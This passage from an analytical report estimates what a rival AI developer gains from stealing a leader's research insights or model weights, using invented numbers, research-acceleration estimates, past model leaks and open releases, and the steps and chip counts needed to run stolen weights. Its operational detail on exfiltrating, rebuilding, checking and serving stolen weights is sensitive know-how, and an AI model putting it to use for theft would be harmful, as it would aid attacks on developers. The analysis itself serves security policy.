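In Gan's equation, diffusion can bring the follower arbitrarily close to the leader if *δ* is large enough. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give a reason to doubt this for insights. They model an AI system's performance as the result of how much a developer spends on computing power, how much computing a dollar buys, and how efficiently the algorithms use it. As chips and algorithms improve, a given result costs less. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

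Each improvement has two effects. The access effect lets more developers reach a level of capability that used to be too expensive for them. The performance effect lets every developer get more from the same budget. Capabilities therefore spread, but the biggest spender stays ahead, because a technique that helps a smaller rival match last year's best model also helps the biggest spender build a better one.

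Suppose the leader has ten times the follower's computing power and also knows techniques that make computing go three times as far, so its effective advantage is thirtyfold. If the follower steals all those techniques, the advantage falls to tenfold and stays there until one of them buys more chips. Stealing model weights is different because the leader has already done the training. Pilz and colleagues mention this kind of theft only briefly, as a way for a follower to get around the constraints in their model.

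In these models, a follower can also catch up when a task has a ceiling. For example, software has recognised handwritten digits with more than 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better model for that task is no longer worth much. As the leader approaches such a ceiling, its useful progress slows, and the stationary gap shrinks even if diffusion doesn't change.

Diffusion has become harder. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. By their account, new techniques now spread mainly when employees change companies. If so, *δ* has been falling, and a rival that wants to avoid falling further behind has more reason to steal.

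### Why a steady lag does not identify the cause

A steady six-month lag shows only that the follower is advancing as fast as the leader. In the equation, this means *a* + 6*δ* = 1, which many combinations of *a* and *δ* satisfy. The follower could do all its own research and learn nothing from the leader (*a* = 1, *δ* = 0), or do none and close a sixth of the gap each month (*a* = 0, *δ* = 1/6). The time the follower takes to catch up once the leader stops would distinguish these cases, but no leader has ever stopped long enough for anyone to measure it.

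A change in the leader's pace offers a weaker test. According to Epoch AI's figures, frontier progress nearly doubled in speed in 2024. A rival that stayed at the old pace would have fallen almost half a month further behind every month, or about 11 months by the spring of 2026. The best Chinese models lost far less ground than that, so their developers must have sped up too. A large *δ* would explain this, but buying more chips or using AI in their own research would explain it equally well. An unnoticed theft could also have contributed, in which case its effect is already included in the 81 percent.

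Developers can also converge without learning from each other. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) presents a model in which developers divide their investment among skills such as mathematics and coding to beat their competitors. Although no knowledge passes between them, they can end up at similar levels because each further improvement costs more than the last, and the leader reaches the more expensive improvements first. In data from LM Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models, Raman and colleagues find that developers improve more in the categories where they lag.

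They also find that developers keep their particular strengths while the overall gap shrinks. A single number for capability doesn't show this, but it affects how much a rival gains from theft. A rival six months behind overall might be level in mathematics and a year behind in coding, so a stolen model would give it almost nothing in mathematics and a large advance in coding.

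## How stolen research insights add up when AI does the research

Gan's equation treats a finished model that reaches the rival the same as an idea for building one. But if both stop arriving, the last model the rival received becomes outdated, while it can keep using the insights it already has in every model it trains. If AI models do much of the research, the better models trained with those insights may also help the rival find more of its own.

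### What a stolen insight is worth

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this a generative advantage. They think it makes some insights worth more than any single model, because whoever holds them can build frontier AI as well as use it. How much a thief gains depends on how long the insight stays useful and how well it transfers.

An insight's shelf life is how long it gives its holder an advantage. It ends when a better technique replaces the insight or when competitors discover it themselves. Competitors discover some insights quickly because they can see them at work. Anyone who used the first reasoning models could tell that they worked through a problem before answering, so other developers knew what to look for. A subtle training trick may leave no trace outside the company, so someone who steals it could keep the advantage for longer.

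Transferability is how easily an insight carries over to other models, chips or tasks. A rule for dividing a computing budget between a larger model and more training data is useful to almost anyone who trains language models. Code that speeds up a model by reducing how often one chip reads and writes its memory may need rewriting for another. A thief without the chips, data or engineers to make full use of an insight could still sell it to someone who has them, or use it to fix one weakness in its own models.

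Insights can also be very small. The *Security Forecast* by AI 2027 compares stealing 2 terabytes of model weights a month with stealing 1 kilobyte of insights, a tenth of the most useful 10 kilobytes that the leader's researchers produce that month. One kilobyte is about 170 words of plain text. The forecast puts the difference at about a millionfold, but its figures give a factor of two billion. It also assumes that about 1,000 employees of a leading American company have broad access to such insights and could probably reproduce them from memory.

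These figures are guesses, and nobody has shown that 170 words would capture a tenth of a month's progress. Some insights are much larger. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a complete system for training a model can run to tens of thousands of lines of code. Limiting how much data can leave a data centre could stop thieves from taking the weights, but not the shortest insights.

### A year of theft in invented numbers

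The following example uses invented numbers. The leader finds ten insights a month, and each one lets the same computing power do 3 percent more. The rival finds two a month and steals half of the leader's, with no overlap, so it gains seven a month. Both sides start level. The gains multiply, so a side with *n* insights is 1.03ⁿ times as efficient as it was at the start.

| | Insights after a year | Gain in efficiency | Lag behind the leader |
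|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 120 | 34.7 times | – |
| Rival with theft | 84 | 12.0 times | 3.6 months |
| Rival without theft | 24 | 2.0 times | 9.6 months |

The theft makes the rival about six times as efficient as it would otherwise have been. It reduces the computing power the rival would need to match the leader's results from 17 times the leader's to 2.9 times.

The rival still falls behind, because it gains only seven insights for every ten of the leader's. Its lag grows by 0.3 months each month for as long as the theft continues. Copying every model would keep the lag stable, but to do the same with insights alone, the rival would have to steal eight of the leader's ten. In Gan's equation, lasting access does hold the gap steady, because the flow of knowledge grows with the gap, as if the follower could go back for whatever it had missed. In this example, the rival never gets the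 insights it misses when they are new.

The result also assumes that the stolen insights don't overlap with the rival's own. A rival gains less from theft if its researchers work on the same problems as the leader's. Suppose the leader has also found everything the rival discovers, and the rival steals a random half of the leader's insights. On average, one of the rival's own two discoveries each month is among the stolen ones, so it gains six new insights a month instead of seven, and its efficiency rises 8.4-fold instead of 12-fold. If the stolen insights included both discoveries every month, its efficiency would rise 5.9-fold.

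A 34.7-fold gain in a year is also more than anyone has measured. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of the yearly gain in computing efficiency from better techniques. These range from 1.5-fold, for the main stage of training in small models, to tenfold, for all techniques together. If the leader's 120 insights add up to a tenfold gain, the rival's efficiency rises 5.0-fold with theft and 1.6-fold without. If they add up to threefold, the middle estimate, it rises 2.2-fold with theft and 1.2-fold without. In the threefold case, theft makes the rival less than twice as efficient as it would have been, which is useful but much less than the sixfold difference in the example.

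### When each discovery speeds up the next

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, in their example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, describe the thief's advantage as compounding with each generation of models. A single insight doesn't compound by itself. If it makes training 3 percent more efficient, the gain is the same 3 percent for the next model and the one after that. Several insights compound in the sense that their gains multiply, but they compound in a stronger sense only if having more of them also makes the next one easier to find.

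Suppose, in the same example, that each insight a side holds raises its own rate of discovery by half a percent of the starting rate. Once each side held 100 insights, the leader's discoveries would have risen from ten a month to 15, and the rival's own discoveries from two to three. The rival still steals half of what the leader finds, but now it loses access after one year.

| | Rival without theft | Rival with theft in the first year |
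|---|---|---|
| Insights held after 12 months | 25 | 112 |
| Own discoveries per month at that point | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| Lag after 12 months | 9.6 months | 3.1 months |
| Own discoveries in the second year | 29 | 40 |
| Insights held after 24 months | 54 | 152 |
| Lag after 24 months | 19.2 months | 12.7 months |

In the first year the rival steals 82 insights and finds 30 itself, compared with 25 if it had stolen nothing. The boost to its own research is small at first because the stolen insights take time to accumulate. In the second year it steals nothing but still finds 11 more insights than it otherwise would have, so its advantage over a rival that never stole grows from 87 insights to 98.

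After one year, the theft has cut the rival's lag by 6.5 months, and after two years the reduction is still 6.5 months. In the earlier arithmetic, a single theft of weights also cut the lag by about six months, but the entire reduction was gone six months later.

However, the example assumes that the rival would never have got the stolen insights otherwise. Suppose it would have learned the same 82 insights from publications and new employees, each a year after the leader found it. By month 24 it would have held 141 insights without stealing anything, and the theft would have added only 11 more. The theft would have cut its lag by about three weeks instead of 6.5 months. The rival's only lasting gain would be the extra discoveries it made while it had the insights early.

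How long the leader's insights would otherwise stay secret therefore matters even more than how many are stolen. The rival's gain lasts about that long, which could be many years. If most of the techniques become common knowledge within a year, the head start is temporary, much like the one from stealing a model.

### A stolen model as a research worker

A rival could also speed up its research by stealing the model that does the leader's research. Banerjee gives the example of a stolen, unreleased model that makes AI research five times as fast. The thief can give the model research tasks without understanding how the leader built it.

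Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, expects a thief to learn the stolen model's architecture but not much else about how it was built. If the leader had trained the model on its own internal documents, though, the thief might be able to get trade secrets out of it by asking. One reader of the post doubted that this would work on current models. Banerjee also suspects that an attacker who could steal the weights would probably have stolen many of the research insights already.

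The amount of work a thief can get from a stolen model depends on how many copies it can run. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. A thief with the same model but a tenth as many chips for running agents could run about 3,000.

A better model can partly make up for fewer copies. Cunningham and colleagues describe AI labour as the computing power spent on running models, multiplied by a factor for their capability. The estimates they cite imply that one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index is worth 16 to 35 percent more computing power. By this formula, a rival that switched to a model eight points better would increase its AI labour as much as if it ran 3 to 11 times as many copies of the old one. Eight points is about the gap between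 the best downloadable models and the best closed ones in 2026. The estimates rest on a 2023 study and combine results from different tasks and generations of models, so even this wide range may be wrong.

AI labour is also only part of research. Suppose running AI models accounts for a fifth of the rival's research spending, and the rest goes to human researchers and computing power for experiments. In the simplest version of the economists' formula, 3 to 11 times as much AI labour raises total research effort by 27 to 62 percent, far less than the fivefold speedup in Banerjee's example. No developer has published the real share, so the one-fifth figure is an assumption.

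Experiments are probably the tighter limit for a rival with few chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and only 10 percent for the final training of models. With a stolen model, a rival could come up with many more experiments than it had the chips to run. If waiting for experiments takes up half of a project's time, even an AI that did everything else instantly would only double the project's speed. Studies of how far AI labour can replace experiments have been inconclusive.

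*Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion column in The Cipher Brief, suggests that Chinese developers could get around the shortage of chips by distilling a stolen model into smaller ones that need less computing power to run. They could then run more research agents on the same chips, if the smaller models were still good enough at research. But distillation wouldn't give them any more computing power for testing the agents' ideas.

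### What a fixed lag means when progress accelerates

A rival that copied every model would get each new AI research worker soon after the leader did. It would stay the same number of months behind, but the ratio of the leader's efficiency to its own would grow as progress sped up. If the leader's efficiency doubles every *T* months, a rival that is *d* months behind trails by a factor of 2^(*d*/*T*).

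A leader two months ahead is 1.4 times as efficient as the rival if efficiency doubles every four months, and four times as efficient if it doubles every month. To keep the ratio at 1.4 in the faster case, the rival would have to cut its lag to two weeks.

Doubling every four months means an eightfold gain in a year, close to the highest estimate Cunningham and colleagues cite. Doubling every month would mean a gain of about 4,000 times in a year, far beyond anything on record. The rival's position would worsen this much only if AI made research many times faster than today. In that case, even a rival that copied every model within two months would need four times the leader's computing power to match its results.

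### How much AI speeds up AI research today

The example in which each discovery speeds up the next makes the strong assumption that the leader's efficiency grows by a larger percentage every month, even though its staff and chips stay the same. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration. Whether it occurs depends on two opposing effects. New ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, while better AI makes research more productive. The economists calculate how strong the second effect must be to outweigh the first.

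Their calculation follows a gain through one full circle:

1. A 1 percent gain in efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 0.065 points.
2. If each point makes research 15 percent more productive, those 0.065 points add about 1 percent to research effort.
3. Research effort and efficiency have both grown about threefold a year, so 1 percent more effort eventually yields about 1 percent more efficiency.

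At 15 percent per point, each gain produces another of the same size. If the developer adds no people or chips, progress accelerates above that value and slows below it.

Cunningham and colleagues base their estimate of the actual value on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic published in April 2026. The company's technical staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. AI had almost no effect on such work in early 2025, and the best Claude models have since gained 16 index points. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point. The gain would have had to be about ninefold to reach the threshold.

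The economists think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers put the gain at 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4 percent per point. Such surveys are weak evidence, though. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and noted that people find it hard to estimate their own speedup.

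The threshold is also uncertain. It is 15 percent if efficiency grows threefold a year, but about 7 percent if efficiency grows tenfold, the highest estimate, and research effort still grows threefold. Anthropic's 9 percent would then be above the threshold, while the 2 to 4 percent from METR's survey would still be below it. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

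If the value is below the threshold, the compounding example is wrong about what happens after the theft ends. The stolen insights would give the rival better AI, but its next discoveries would be harder, and the better AI would only partly make up for that. Its own research would then advance by a smaller percentage each month than if it had stolen nothing. The advantage from the theft would slowly shrink, even if none of the stolen insights became public.

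AI's help with research is growing quickly. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic introduced regular figures on how much of its research AI performs. Mint reported that AI led 26 percent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means that the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. AI either led or collaborated closely with people on more than 90 percent of the work, but it did not work entirely on its own in any area.

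When AI does a share of the work, the rest of the work limits the speedup. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole job would go only 1.35 times as fast. At Anthropic, human review of code became the bottleneck once Claude was writing most of it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

METR's investigation of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 gives more direct evidence. METR had about 11 weeks of access to internal data and interviewed employees. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR found the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR ruled out growth in the computing power used for training as the reason, and its best guess was that AI itself had caused much of the acceleration. But the finding covers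 well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and progress on messier work may not have sped up as much. It also doesn't show that the acceleration would continue with a constant staff and budget, since staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025.

Anthropic removed many details from METR's report before publication. Co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that describing exactly what drives the speedup would risk giving others a roadmap for going faster. If he is right, know-how about using AI for research is an insight worth stealing. It would directly help a rival make discoveries faster, while most other insights improve only its models.

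Acceleration might also stop after a while. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of building a model more than others, so the parts it helps less would limit overall progress. If two necessary steps cost the same and AI improves only one of them, the total cost can fall by at most half. A temporary acceleration would still help a rival that was stealing insights at the time, but the gains in the compounding example would level off.

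### Insights that need more chips

An insight may be worth less to a small developer than to a large one, although the calculations so far assume it is worth the same to both. Cunningham and colleagues cite research in which Hans Gundlach and others found that better techniques in the main stage of training made computing power go 2.5 times further each year for the largest models, but only 1.5 times further for small ones. At those rates, three years of the same insights would make computing power go 15.6 times further for a developer at the frontier and 3.4 times further for one that trained only small models.

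The economists illustrate this with an extreme case, in which a technique helps only as far as a developer has the computing power to exploit it. Let *A* be the quality of a developer's techniques and *T* its computing power for training. If scale didn't matter, capability would be *A* × *T*. In the extreme case it is

capability = the smaller of *A* and *T*, multiplied by *T*

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the leader has *A* = 100 and *T* = 100, while the rival has *A* = 5 and *T* = 10. If the rival steals all of the leader's techniques and scale doesn't matter, its capability rises twentyfold, from 50 to 1,000. In the extreme case, where ten units of computing power can't use anything better than *A* = 10, its capability only doubles, from 50 to 100. Real techniques are probably somewhere in between. A rival with few chips is therefore worse off than in the model by Pilz and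 colleagues, where stealing every technique at least removes the leader's advantage in techniques.

DeepSeek is the usual example of a company that made up for having fewer chips with better techniques. It reported spending $5.6 million on computing power for the final training of its V3 model. As Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note, that figure leaves out the earlier research and experiments, and analysts put the company's total spending on servers at around $1.6 billion. A rival with only $5.6 million could not have developed the techniques, and might not have been able to adapt stolen ones.

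A rival that can't yet use a stolen insight may still use it later. If the rival in the extreme case got four times as much computing power, its capability would be 200 with its own techniques and 1,600 with the stolen ones. The theft, which at first only doubled its capability, would then multiply it by eight, as long as the techniques had not become public by the time the chips arrived.

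## How long it takes to put stolen weights to use

A shortage of chips also delays a rival that steals finished models. The turnaround time *d* is the shortest lag that copying can give, and most of the earlier calculations assumed it was two months. Nobody has published the timetable of a real theft of model weights. The closest evidence comes from two leaked models and from models whose developers let anyone download the weights, because in both cases outsiders had to get somebody else's file working.

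Once it has access to the file, the rival has six jobs:

1. Transfer the file to its own machines.
2. Rebuild the software that runs the model.
3. Adapt that software, if its chips differ from the leader's.
4. Check that the copy is complete, works properly and contains no unwelcome changes.
5. Connect the model to tools and to the people or programs that will use it.
6. Find enough chips to serve it.

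### Two models that leaked

In February 2023, Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access. A link to the files appeared on the forum 4chan on 3 March, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. A week later the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a program for running the models on a laptop. Willison (2023), in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, describes running the smallest model on his laptop that night and the next smallest the following morning. Compression had shrunk the two files to 4 GB and just under 8 GB. By 13 March other people had run the smallest model on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobby computer, and on a phone, though the phone took 26 seconds for each token (a word or part of a word).

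The largest LLaMA model had 65 billion parameters, the learned numbers that make up the weights. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that one user ran the model on a single Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip.

The second leak took even less time to put to use. On 28 January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Two days later, another user had run it and posted its score on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional intelligence. The model scored higher than every other except GPT-4, according to the post, which is reproduced in TechBriefly's *Mistral Medium leak unveils Miqu 70b and Mistral 70b* (2024). VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports that Arthur Mensch, the head of the French company Mistral, then confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked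 a compressed copy of an old Mistral model. By then, someone had converted the compressed copy into a fuller format.

The leaked LLaMA and Mistral models were easier to obtain and use than stolen weights would be. Meta had described LLaMA in a public paper, and Mistral had made its model by retraining Meta's Llama 2, which many people already knew how to run. Both developers had also given the files to outsiders, so the leaks don't show how long a break-in takes. RAND (2024), an earlier report on protecting weights, cites the two cases as at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of a leading model.

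### Open models on release day

A thief today would want a much larger model than LLaMA. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, according to *The Middle Kingdom Moves* in the newsletter AI Central. That is about 25 times as many as the largest LLaMA. DeepSeek published the weights on 24 April 2026, and outsiders could run the model the same day.

| Model | Weights available | What outsiders had working | Days |
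|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, smaller versions | 3 March 2023 | New software for laptops | 7 |
| Mistral's leaked model | 28 January 2024 | A benchmark on a user's own machine | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2-Exp | 29 September 2025 | Outside serving software | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 24 April 2026 | Outside serving software, and three makes of Chinese chip | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro on AMD chips | 24 April 2026 | A first, very slow run | 1 |
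| DeepSeek V4.1 | September 2026 | Outside serving software | 0 |

The 2025 entry comes from vLLM (2025), the team behind a widely used open-source program for serving language models. LMSYS's *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0* (2026) announced that a rival program, SGLang, could serve V4 on launch day and that a companion program could train it further. The market research firm TrendForce reported that Huawei, Cambricon and Hygon chips all supported V4 on its release day, the first time Chinese chipmakers had managed this together.

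The counts of zero days between publication and first use leave out the work done before publication. In July 2026 vLLM (2026) described its preparations for Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot had not yet published. The team was already writing the software, preparing installation guides and testing the system under realistic conditions. K3's design required changes to the core of vLLM, and Moonshot engineers contributed some of the code.

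A thief with similar engineers and chips would need at least as long as outsiders did in these cases. The developer of an open model wants outsiders to succeed, so it publishes documentation, supplies code and fixes mistakes that users report. Thousands of people try the model and tell each other what works. A thief has to keep its copy secret and can't ask the developer why an answer looks wrong.

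Lasting access would make up for some of this. A thief who could read the leader's code and internal manuals might start preparing before the leader finished training, as the vLLM team did. An informant at the company could also answer questions. With this help, a thief could approach the release-day results but would have no obvious way to beat them.

### Moving the file and rebuilding the model

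At 8 bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up about one terabyte, and transferring that much data unnoticed could take a long time. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) finds that compression can cut the time from months to days. With that reduction, a rival that copies every model could stay close to the leader instead of gaining almost nothing.

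RAND names only two things a thief needs besides the weights: the computing power to run the model and its architecture, the plan for how the weights combine to turn a question into an answer. According to RAND, the architecture, like other insights, is harder to protect than the weights. The thief might also be able to work out some of it from the structure of the weights.

It is very unclear how long this would take without any of the leader's code. In *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, a forum discussion, one participant guessed anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how many new ideas the design contained. Another thought that a thief could learn a good deal about the design from the file, and could try the standard options for one missing detail, the simple formula that each layer of the model applies to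 its results. But this participant doubted that trial and error alone could recover the whole design of a frontier model.

These are informal guesses, and participants pointed out that anyone able to steal the weights could probably steal at least part of the code. If so, the rival has to get unfamiliar software working outside the system it was written for. A few weeks seems reasonable for a first attempt, since engineers have done the same with open models in that time or less, though with better documentation. A rival that got the weights but no code might still be working on the first model when the leader released its next one.

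### Running the model on other chips

A Chinese rival might have to run the stolen model on chips the leader never wrote software for. Most programs for serving models were built around CUDA, Nvidia's software for its own chips. Chipmakers such as Huawei therefore had to spend a lot of time adapting each model themselves, an analyst told the state-run Global Times (Chu 2026, *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*).

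V4 ran on Huawei's chips on release day because the two companies had prepared for it. DeepSeek had spent months reworking its software for the chips, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026). It wanted the software to be tuned to the hardware, not merely compatible with it. Republic World's *US-China AI Race Heats Up As DeepSeek’s V4 Lands With Huawei Chips* noted that some analysts had expected V4 more than two months earlier. The change of chips may have caused part of that delay, but other problems may have caused it too.

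A model can run on a chip well before it runs efficiently. *MI355X DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SGLang*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, tracked the model's speed on AMD's MI355X chips after its release. On the first day, each chip processed about 20 tokens a second. After 26 days and 31 rounds of improvements to the code, each processed 2,256. A thief using the first day's code would have needed about 110 times as many chips to do the same amount of work as with the improved code.

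The same model worked well on Nvidia's chips from the start, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance*. PyTorch's *Serving DeepSeek-V4 on GB300 with SGLang* reports that output still rose from about 2,200 tokens a second per chip in April to about 11,200 in June, while each user got answers at the same speed.

Chinese chips can now also handle heavy use, and Huawei's are good enough to serve a capable model to paying customers. In December 2026, DeepSeek disclosed a two-hour sample of its traffic on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). The requests averaged about 98,000 tokens, yet half of the answers began within 277 milliseconds. These are DeepSeek's own figures for V4.1 Flash, a smaller model than V4-Pro, and the system had already processed most of the text in earlier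 requests.

Feng (2026) reports in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* that Chinese chipmakers have succeeded at running models but struggle with the more complex work of training them. A rival that wanted to improve a stolen model might therefore need its Nvidia chips for that work, even if Huawei's chips were enough for everything else.

### Checking the copy

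Missing files are usually easy to notice. A user posted the log of a compressed version of V4-Flash loading on a desktop computer in *DeepSeekV4-Flash hybrid quant, 1x DGX Spark*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum. The log lists a missing index file by name and shows that the weights took two and a half minutes to load. A rival could find errors like this in an afternoon.

Mistakes that leave the model working but make it slightly worse are harder to find. A participant in the forum discussion about stolen weights recalled that Google's open model Gemma took considerable effort to get working properly, despite a paper describing it and an existing, though faulty, implementation. In the weeks after V4's release, developers were still fixing bugs that made the service unstable.

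If a stolen copy performed poorly, the thief would have to work out whether the model itself was weak, the copied file was faulty, or the thief's own software was to blame. If the leader had already released the model, the thief could compare the copy's answers with the original's and its scores with the published ones. Unreleased models would put a thief furthest ahead, but they would also be the hardest to check because there would be no public answers or scores to compare against.

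The leader might also have changed the copy on purpose. The leaked Mistral model contained a watermark, a hidden mark that identifies a copy's source. According to Analytics India Magazine, the person who posted LLaMA's files had left in an identifier meant for tracing leaks. Neither mark stopped the models from working. A change that made a model fail only on certain tasks would be a bigger problem, because brief testing could easily miss it.

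The leaks and open releases offer little evidence on how long a careful check takes. People who download a free model can find its faults as they use it. A government that wants to use a stolen model for weapons research or to write its own software would presumably check it more carefully, and might spend several weeks checking the first copy.

### Tools and interfaces

A model that only answers questions is less useful than one that can search files, run code and work on a task for hours. These abilities depend on ordinary software around the model, much of which is public. DeepSeek made V4 accept requests in the formats that OpenAI and Anthropic use, and published instructions for connecting it to existing coding tools. According to AI Central, a developer can follow these instructions in less than a minute.

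The thief also has to format requests as they were in the model's training, including the special markers that show where a message or a tool's result begins. A model can perform much worse if these are wrong. The person who uploaded the Mistral model had told users which format to use. TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026) describes the component that DeepSeek publishes to prepare V4.1 Flash's input and process its output. This job might take a few days if the thief had the leader's equivalent code. Otherwise, the thief would have to experiment, but could do so while other engineers made the model faster.

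### Thirteen chips or thousands

To run one copy of a stolen model, a rival normally needs enough accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, to hold all the weights in memory. A trillion parameters at 8 bits take up 1,000 GB, which requires at least thirteen accelerators with 80 GB each. Servers commonly hold eight, so in practice the rival would use two servers and have three accelerators' worth of memory left for the text the model is working on.

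| Model size and precision | Memory for the weights | Accelerators with 80 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion parameters, 8 bits | 1,000 GB | 13 |
| 1 trillion parameters, 4 bits | 500 GB | 7 |
| 1.6 trillion parameters, 8 bits | 1,600 GB | 20 |
| 1.6 trillion parameters, 4 bits | 800 GB | 10 |

Chips with more memory lower these numbers. The Ascend 950 that Shan and Patel (2026) tested in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* has about 137 GB, so eight of them could hold a trillion parameters at 8 bits. Any serious AI company has that many chips, and so do many universities. One running copy is enough to test the model, measure its abilities or let a small group of specialists use it.

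Running thousands of research agents takes far more chips. The June measurements of V4-Pro on Nvidia's GB300 chips allow a rough estimate. In that test, each chip handled 11,200 tokens a second, and each user received about 50 tokens a second. The model read eight tokens for every one it wrote. If the 11,200 tokens include both reading and writing, each chip writes about 1,240 tokens a second, enough for about 25 agents at 50 tokens a second each.

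On these assumptions, Anthropic's 30,000 or so internal agents would need about 1,200 GB300 chips with the June software, or about 6,100 with the less efficient April software. A chat service with a million people waiting for answers at once would need about 40,000 chips with the June software. If the measured speed counts only written tokens, these chip counts are all nine times too high. Real agents pause while their code runs, which saves chips, but they often read much longer texts, which uses more.

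Engineering can therefore substitute for chips, but only after a delay. A rival with 1,200 chips could run only about 6,000 agents when its copy first worked. It would reach 30,000 about two months later if its engineers improved the software as quickly as SGLang's developers did. What the rival wants the model for determines which of these dates marks the end of *d*.

Buying more chips might take longer than all the software work. Shan and Patel write that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs". The US government agreed in January 2026 to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China, but disputes over the terms were still delaying deliveries in April, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips*.

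Money is less of an obstacle. RAND cites a reported cost of $78 million to train GPT-4 and an estimate of less than half a cent per thousand tokens generated. At that rate, $78 million would pay for a stolen copy to generate more than 15 trillion tokens.

### Why the tenth copy is faster

A rival with lasting access has to repeat this process for every new model, but some of the work carries over. It already has the chips, and can switch them from the old model to the new one unless the new one is much larger. Its engineers know the leader's code, and the tests and tools from the previous copy will mostly still work. They might also use the previous copy to help write the software for the next one.

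Engineers can also do several jobs at once. Code is much smaller than weights, so the rival can start on the software while the weights are still arriving. Another team can prepare the tools and tests. But the rival can't run the real model until it has all the weights, and it can't do the final checks until the software works on the chips it intends to use.

The next table gives illustrative guesses, in days, for a rival that has the leader's code and enough chips. Software work starts at the same time as the transfer, adaptation to other chips follows the software work, and the checks come last.

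| | First copy | Tenth copy |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer | 10 | 10 |
| Software | 30 | 5 |
| Adaptation to other chips | 45 | 10 |
| Checks | 14 | 7 |
| Tools, alongside the software | 7 | 1 |
| **Total on the leader's type of chip** | **44** | **17** |
| **Total on other chips** | **89** | **22** |

In this example, *d* falls from about six weeks to two and a half weeks on the leader's type of chip, and from three months to about three weeks on other chips. The two months used in the earlier calculations would be reasonable for a first copy but too long for a tenth. With practice, the rival would finish each copy in less than a month and a half, which was the recent gap between one record-setting model and the next.

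A slow transfer would remove most of this gain. If each file took 90 days to arrive, the first copy on the leader's type of chip would take 104 days and the tenth would take 97, so the rival's experience would save it only a week.

A new design can also make some of a thief's practice with earlier models less useful. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day‑0 Support for DeepSeek‑V4.1* (2026) describes several changes in how V4.1, released less than five months after V4, stores and retrieves the text it has processed. SGLang supported the new design on release day, so an experienced team can evidently keep up when it gets the details in time. A thief would have to find the changes in the leader's code, so a leader that redesigned its models often would keep the thief's turnaround closer to what it was for the first stolen model.

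## What observed copying of deployed models shows

A rival that distils a model skips most of the work of getting stolen weights to run, because the leader runs the model for it. When a better model comes out, the rival can start collecting answers from that one instead. American developers have accused several Chinese companies of distilling their models for months at a time. These campaigns come closer to continuous theft than any other reported copying.

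### How distillation differs from taking the file

A rival has to be able to use a model before it can distill it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories to distill models that were on general sale. The company saw no attempts to distill Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it had not released to the general public.

The distiller also gets only part of what the model can do. When the White House accused foreign companies of distillation in April 2026, its memorandum conceded that their copies don't match the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

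The distiller still has to train its own model, which takes chips, time and skill. Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, call this a genuine research challenge. Training on another model's answers can interact unpredictably with a model's earlier training, and it doesn't always improve the model.

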